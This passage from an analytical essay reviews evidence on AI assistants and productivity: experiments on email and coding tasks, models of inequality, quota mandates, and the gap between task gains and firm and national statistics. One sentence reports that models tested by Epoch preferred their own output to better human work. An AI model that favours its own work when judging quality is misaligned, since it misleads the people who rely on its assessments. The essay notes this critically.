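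Cruces and colleagues think the assistant also helped people structure the problem by working out which facts mattered and how to organise them. But someone who receives a complete answer also receives its structure, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant helped people think or replaced their thinking.

An experiment by Chen and Chan, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise, comes closer to separating them. In it, 355 people wrote ads for a phone case. When the AI acted as a "sounding board" and commented on people's own ideas, it improved the work of those without marketing expertise and didn't harm the experts' work. When it acted as a "ghostwriter" and produced the text, the experts did worse, apparently because they stuck too closely to its draft. An assistant can therefore help without writing the answer. But Aristotle, which was designed to guide managers through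 a method of reasoning, didn't improve their plans on average.

Skill at writing prompts seems to matter less than people often assume. In Argentina, asking about the whole task mattered more than phrasing the request well, and neither the suggested prompts at Procter & Gamble nor the consultants' short lesson in prompting reliably helped. But these tasks were all fairly self-contained, and prompting may matter more when the user has to supply company facts that the AI can't access.

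When the AI was good at the task, effort mattered surprisingly little to the quality of the final answer, as shown by the Argentine participants who hurried but had a lot of help from the AI. Effort should matter more when the AI makes mistakes, but only if people know where to apply it. In another experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, 732 people used an AI's estimates to judge whether people in photographs were over 21. Among participants of equal ability, those with a better sense of when they were likely to be wrong gained more from the AI, because they knew when to listen to it.

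### Why weaker performers often gain most

If an assistant can write a good answer, a person who would have written a bad one has more to gain from using it. Of the 26 papers in Coupé and Wu's collection that compared users, 16 found that the less skilled or experienced gained most. In six, the result depended on which outcome was measured. In the other four, strong performers gained most or everyone gained about equally.

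Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, built a mathematical model to explain why the results differ. In its simplest form, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output depends on skill at both:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

Suppose the tasks are writing and judgement, and an AI can only do the writing. A worker hands the writing over if the AI is better at it than they are, and otherwise does it themselves. A weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and a stronger worker has a skill of 9 at both.

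| AI's writing skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first, the AI helps only the weaker worker, so the gap narrows. Once it writes better than both of them, both use it, and the remaining difference comes from their judgement. Better writing is worth more to the person with better judgement, so the gap then grows and eventually exceeds the original one. In the 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers say that many of the cases they study follow this pattern.

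Whether the gap grows depends partly on how we measure inequality. Without AI, the stronger worker produces 2.25 times as much as the weaker one. When both use the AI, the ratio is 1.5, however good the AI becomes. If a firm paid per unit of output, the difference in their pay would grow in pesos or dollars as the AI improved, but it would be smaller in percentage terms than before the AI arrived.

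AI can also widen the gap from the start if the more productive worker is bad at the task the AI takes over. Suppose one analyst has a skill of 16 at judgement and 4 at writing, and produces 8. A colleague has a skill of 1 at judgement and 16 at writing, and produces 4. An AI with a writing skill of 9 raises the first analyst's output to 12 but leaves the colleague's at 4, so the gap doubles from 4 to 8.

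Benzell and Myers therefore argue that we need to know whether people who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the others. In American data on 1,618 workers, maths and verbal SAT scores had a correlation of 0.61, and they were positively correlated in every industry and occupation examined. When skills are correlated in this way and the AI is better than weak workers but not the best ones, the model predicts levelling. This may be why most experiments so far have found levelling.

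If a firm hires people who are about equally good overall, those who write especially well will tend to be weaker at something else. An assistant that writes might then help a different group in the firm than in the general population. This is another reason not to expect a firm's own trial to match the Argentine result.

Several experiments contradict the model's assumption that people know when the AI is better than they are. In one described by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 349 Korean students used ChatGPT for reading, maths and computing problems. It lowered their maths scores, and the weaker students lost most because they had trouble spotting its wrong answers. Kenyan business owners who were already struggling may have had similar trouble spotting bad business advice.

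People may also need skill to use good material. In a university debating competition with 129 students, only the best debaters benefited from preparing with ChatGPT. They could pick out the strong arguments, but still had to deliver them and respond to an opponent.

How a firm divides the work can also matter. In a telemarketing trial, a chatbot made the first contact and passed interested customers to 40 human sales agents. The better agents made more sales. The weaker ones worked more slowly because the chatbot had taken over the easy part of the job, leaving them with harder conversations. Dividing the work may therefore improve the average result, as Vaccaro and colleagues' findings suggest, while widening the gap between workers.

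### What stronger models might change

The newest model in the table is GPT-4.1, and much stronger models were available by the end of 2026. Tests of AI working alone give some idea of what has changed.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

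These projects are much closer to whole jobs than the Argentine email is. An AI that can complete two in five of them would probably do very well on a short email with all the facts attached. People might gain more from using it, but they would also have less to add to what it writes.

Whether AI saves labour on larger projects depends on how long people take to check the results. Suppose a freelancer gives an AI 100 projects, checks them all, and redoes the failures from scratch. If the AI succeeds on 41 and checking takes a fifth as long as doing a project, the total work equals 79 projects (59 redone plus 20 for checking), a saving of 21%. If checking takes two-fifths as long, the saving falls to 1%. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, the freelancer would have lost time in both cases. In practice, people can often repair a failed attempt, which would increase the saving.

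Current models still fall short on some professional work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

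On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings, so a knowledgeable person could still add a good deal. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful about using them as the only check on quality.

Epoch's test covers one organisation's tasks, judged by its own staff's standards, so other employers might get better or worse results. Neither this test nor the Remote Labor Index measures how well a person does with the AI's help. A current version of the Argentine experiment could measure this by giving the same email task to people alone, to people with a new model, and to the model alone. It should also include a version of the report with a misleading figure, to test whether people notice a mistake that the model misses.

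## From a faster task to a more productive job or firm

Even an up-to-date version of the Argentine experiment would only measure how well people answer one email. For a whole job to become more productive, such tasks must make up a substantial part of the job, and the worker must choose to use the assistant for them. Someone then has to check the results, colleagues have to keep up with the faster pace, and the firm has to put the saved time to valuable use. The gain can shrink at every step, so a company's accounts may show only a small effect even when a simulation shows a large one.

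### How 40% becomes 3%

Suppose an assistant cuts the time for certain writing tasks by 40%, as ChatGPT did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Suppose also that an office worker spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks, uses the assistant for half of them, and spends a third of the time saved checking the output.

| Step | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| The whole job consists of such tasks | 16 | 40% |
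| The tasks fill only a quarter of the week | 4 | 10% |
| The worker uses the assistant for half of them | 2 | 5% |
| Checking takes back a third of the saving | 1.3 | 3.3% |

The calculation is a simple multiplication:

share of week saved = cut in time × share of week × share of tasks assisted × share of saving left after checking

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.67 ≈ 0.033

The firm's gain from this hour and 20 minutes depends on the last two steps. Output rises by about 3.4% if the worker spends the time on equally productive work, but it doesn't rise if the worker spends it waiting for a colleague's approval or goes home early.

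This worker would save more time by using the assistant more often than by switching to a much better model. Using it for every suitable task would double the saving to 6.7%, while a model that cut the time per task by 60% instead of 40% would raise the saving only to 5%.

The example may be too pessimistic. It leaves out improvements in quality, and work that people couldn't have done without AI, such as the BCG consultants' data science. People probably also use an assistant where it helps most, so the half of tasks they choose may account for more than half of the possible saving.

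Workers' own estimates are of a similar size. The economist Alex Imas's review of the evidence up to March 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, includes an American survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. AI users in the survey thought they saved 5% to 6% of their working hours. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, was 1.4%.

### Choosing to use the assistant

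The simulated tasks resemble what office workers use AI for. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat during one week in February 2026. Almost 60% asked for information or for improvements to existing text. But people didn't use the chatbot for a lot of their work, including, at consulting firms, almost half of the activities that make up consultants' work. The researchers all work at Microsoft, which sees these gaps as room for growth, though some may be work that a chatbot can't do.

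These figures count prompts, not hours, so they can't be used as the "share of week" in the formula. Checking a fact takes one prompt, and so might an analysis that would have taken all afternoon without AI.

Many people with an assistant don't use it every week. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial at 66 large firms, in which some workers got Copilot inside their email, meeting and writing software. Its estimates imply that access raised the share of workers using Copilot in a typical week by only about 40 percentage points. In Argentina, more than 80% of the treatment group used the assistant in a single session, but they had just completed a tutorial and had only one task, which suited the assistant well.

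An employer can require people to use AI, but they may then enter queries without getting more work done. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an assistant trained on its own documents and customer records. The assistant could cut the time a salesperson needed to prepare for a hospital visit from 40 to 60 minutes to about 10, but only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

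The company then told everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine employees who repeatedly fell short about 2% of their monthly pay. In the first month of the rule, 31% of employees used the assistant for the first time. But many of them were just filling a quota. Among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31% were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

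Three months later, headquarters halved the quota. Some branches told their staff immediately, others waited, and 15 kept enforcing the old quota until the end of the year, which let the researchers compare them. The lower quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the reduction, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

Among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see, monthly sales rose by 7% under the lower quota. This is surprisingly large, because avoiding 29 pointless queries at two minutes each would free only about an hour a month, less than 1% of working time. The old quota may have distracted salespeople at the end of the month, when they were trying to close deals. Or the branches that acted quickly may have improved in other ways, although their sales had previously followed the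 same trend as the other branches'. The comparison shows that a company can't judge its gains from AI by counting queries, but because it is between two quotas, it doesn't show how much the assistant itself added to sales.

### Checking the work: evidence from programming

Programmers have to test AI-written code and fit it into a larger program, so their work shows what can happen after the first draft. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 (Hedges' g), but the gain varied greatly with the setting.

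| Setting | Studies | Gain with AI (Hedges' g) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 | 0.448 |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 | 0.975 |

Maier and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks are usually short and well defined. In real projects, programmers have to understand old code, coordinate with colleagues and meet quality standards. An assistant that writes code quickly may not help much with these.

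With only three studies in companies and a p-value of 0.448, the true effect there could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.7, so the table doesn't show that AI is useless in companies.

Part of the difference may also come from measuring gains in SDs, because the same percentage gain equals fewer SDs where results vary more, as they do when developers work on different tasks. Suppose a company's developers complete four tasks a week on average, with an SD of five. An assistant that adds one task a week raises output by 25%, but only by 0.2 SD. In a laboratory experiment where the SD was half the average, the same 25% gain would be 0.5 SD.

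*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers given an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 6% to 46%, and the results differed between the companies. According to MIT Sloan, the gain was 27% to 39% for junior and recently hired developers and 8% to 13% for senior ones.

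These developers also seem to have needed more attempts to get their code right. Imas reports that they ran 38% more builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) and that the share that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. The 26% figure is for finished tasks, so it already reflects the developers' own failed attempts, but not errors that colleagues or customers found later.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

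METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, since each confidence interval runs from a sizeable reduction in time to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 80% of the time on two of them and 10% on the rest. The average saving is 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI helps with most, the trial measures 10%.

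METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is still a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

### When the rest of the work can't keep up

A task can get much faster without the finished product arriving much sooner. If a team writes 10 changes to a program each week and its reviewer can check 12, writing 20 will add only two more a week to the finished program.

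In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that complete whole assignments on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

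| Stage of the work | Output with AI, compared with 1 without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

The developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. AI does much of the coding, but people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when the program is ready.

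They describe how well AI's output can stand in for human effort with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A value near zero means that the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and a high value means that one can easily replace the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

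output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code, human effort and output all equal 1 before AI. If code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. If code rises to 10, output reaches only about 1.26, and more code can't raise it further. To produce more, the firm needs more people at the later stages or AI that can do some of their work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks.

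The number of releases may understate the gain, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single correction. The developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they were about to start a big project. That is less likely to explain the results because the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no such jump when developers adopted tools without AI. The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out the internal software that many companies' programmers write.

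Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to discover them.

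Records from office software are even harder to interpret. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* summarises research on people who used Microsoft's AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks. Adoption was associated with a 21.2% rise in actions in programs such as word processors and a 7.1% rise in communication actions. But more actions don't necessarily mean more output, since someone who corrects a bad draft five times performs more actions than someone who gets it right the first time. Extra messages also take up colleagues' time. The people studied had chosen to use AI heavily, so other changes in their work may explain some of the increase.

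### What happens to the saved time

The trial of Copilot at 66 firms measured time directly. Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 12%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people completed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports that the number of email threads workers replied to changed by less than 2%.

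Some of the time saved may have gone into better work, but the trial didn't measure quality. Some of it went to the workers, since Copilot users also worked less outside regular hours. Working less in the evening makes employees better off and may keep them at the firm longer, but it doesn't increase the firm's output.

People may also spend the time they save on work that matters less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, and the typical respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable in what they produced. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. Without AI, the researcher would not have thought the display worth a week's work, so the gain in value is smaller than the gain in speed.

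Even the lower figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own employees, who knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, gave lower estimates than any other group.

In some businesses, AI can raise revenue regardless of how employees use their time. Fang, Yuan and colleagues ran seven experiments in online retail between autumn 2023 and summer 2024. Imas reports that customer service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions by about 2%. The AI's work went directly to customers, so no employee had to choose to use it or act on the result. This is good evidence that AI can make money for a firm, but by automating work rather than helping employees do it. Some of the extra sales may otherwise have gone to other shops.

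Executives report much smaller effects on whole firms. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, about 70% of firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Another survey, of nearly 750 American executives, implied productivity gains in 2025 of about 0.4% in sectors such as manufacturing and 0.8% in finance and skilled services. Those executives expected the gains to roughly double in 2026.

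Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, argues that such expectations may be the best data available. Past technologies offer no clear precedent, and forecasts by prominent people range from 0.5% extra growth in total over a decade to 10% or 20% a year. Executives see more of the firm than a programmer timing a single task does, but they also have reasons to defend their spending on AI. In the American survey, they perceived gains well above those implied by their firms' revenue.

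### Why pay can stay the same when productivity rises

If AI made office workers much more productive, we might expect their pay to rise. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The researchers compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't.

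By the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, adoption had made no detectable difference to either. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who said they had become much more productive.

Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both tools and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output.

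Employers don't automatically pay people more when they produce more. An accountant's pay depends largely on what other firms would offer and how hard the accountant is to replace. If every accountant can use the same chatbot, they may all become more productive without becoming harder to replace. The firm can keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Recorded hours may not change either, because a salaried worker who finishes early is usually still paid for the full week.

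The Danish result is also compatible with a modest rise in pay. Suppose workers become 3.4% more productive, as in the invented example, and employers pass half of this on to them. Pay would then rise by 1.7%, which the study can't rule out. If productivity had risen by 15% and employers had passed on half, pay would have risen by 7.5%, and the researchers would almost certainly have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence against large gains that workers share in, but weak evidence about productivity itself. Humlum and Vestergaard would have needed firms' revenues to measure productivity, and their financial data stopped in 2022.

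They did find that chatbot users were more likely to change occupation. Those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People often change jobs because they have found a better-paid one, so the chatbot may not have caused the faster growth, but it could have helped some of them qualify for their new jobs.

Employment among young workers fell in the most affected occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which contrasts with Lichtinger and Hosseini's finding for American firms. The Danish study identifies adopters from workers' survey answers and the American one from job advertisements, so they may be measuring different kinds of adoption. The Danish records also end before agents that can do long assignments alone came into wide use.

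### Delayed gains and the national statistics

Imas argues that the gap between experiments and company results is mostly a delay. Participants in experiments get a suitable task, a working tool and often some training, while workers in firms have to find out for themselves where AI helps. In one survey, only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use it. Firms also have to rearrange jobs around the tool, for example by adding reviewers where AI has created a bottleneck. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on records from ChatGPT's business customers, likewise concludes that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

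Productivity can even fall at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign how it handles orders. It pays for the same hours but serves fewer customers, so its measured productivity drops by about 5%. If the new system later lets everyone serve 10% more customers, productivity ends up higher than before. Economists call this dip and recovery a *J-curve*, after its shape on a graph. Ma (2026) describes in Fortune how the idea has become part of the debate about AI.

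The J-curve is plausible but hard to disprove, because disappointing figures can always be attributed to the dip. A better test is whether firms that invest more in reorganising gain more. A study of over 12,000 European firms, which Imas summarises, found that those adopting AI became 4% more productive on average, with larger gains where firms spent more on training. The researchers tried to separate AI's effect from other differences between the firms, but the firms weren't randomly assigned, and well-run ones may both train more and gain more.

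By March 2026, Imas believed that AI had started to show up in American statistics. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer service study, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Jason Furman, another economist, had doubted that AI was visible in the data but changed his mind after the government revised its figures.

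The acceleration looks smaller in Furman's own numbers. He puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year over the six years to the end of 2025, and 2.5% a year over the last two of those years. Growth in the first four years must therefore have averaged about 2.05%, so it has since risen by around half a percentage point. Before many firms were using AI, productivity was already growing faster than it had in the 2010s.

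AI could have caused a rise of this size. If half of all work resembled the invented office job, the 3.4% gain arrived over two years, and firms turned all of the saved time into output, national productivity would grow by an extra 0.85 percentage points a year. If adoption were less complete, or workers took more of the saved time as leisure, the extra growth could easily be half a point or much less.

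AI's effect on national productivity is hard to isolate because there is no control group for a whole economy. Productivity also rises when firms cut staff faster than output, or when spending shifts towards industries that need fewer workers, and statisticians often revise the figures for years afterwards. So estimates of AI's share vary. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, put AI's contribution to growth in 2025 at about 0.01 percentage points. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that AI may have raised productivity by up to 1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release, though it relied on workers' own estimates of the time they saved. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports a rough calculation, based on how much working time involves AI and how much it helps, that suggests only a modest effect so far.
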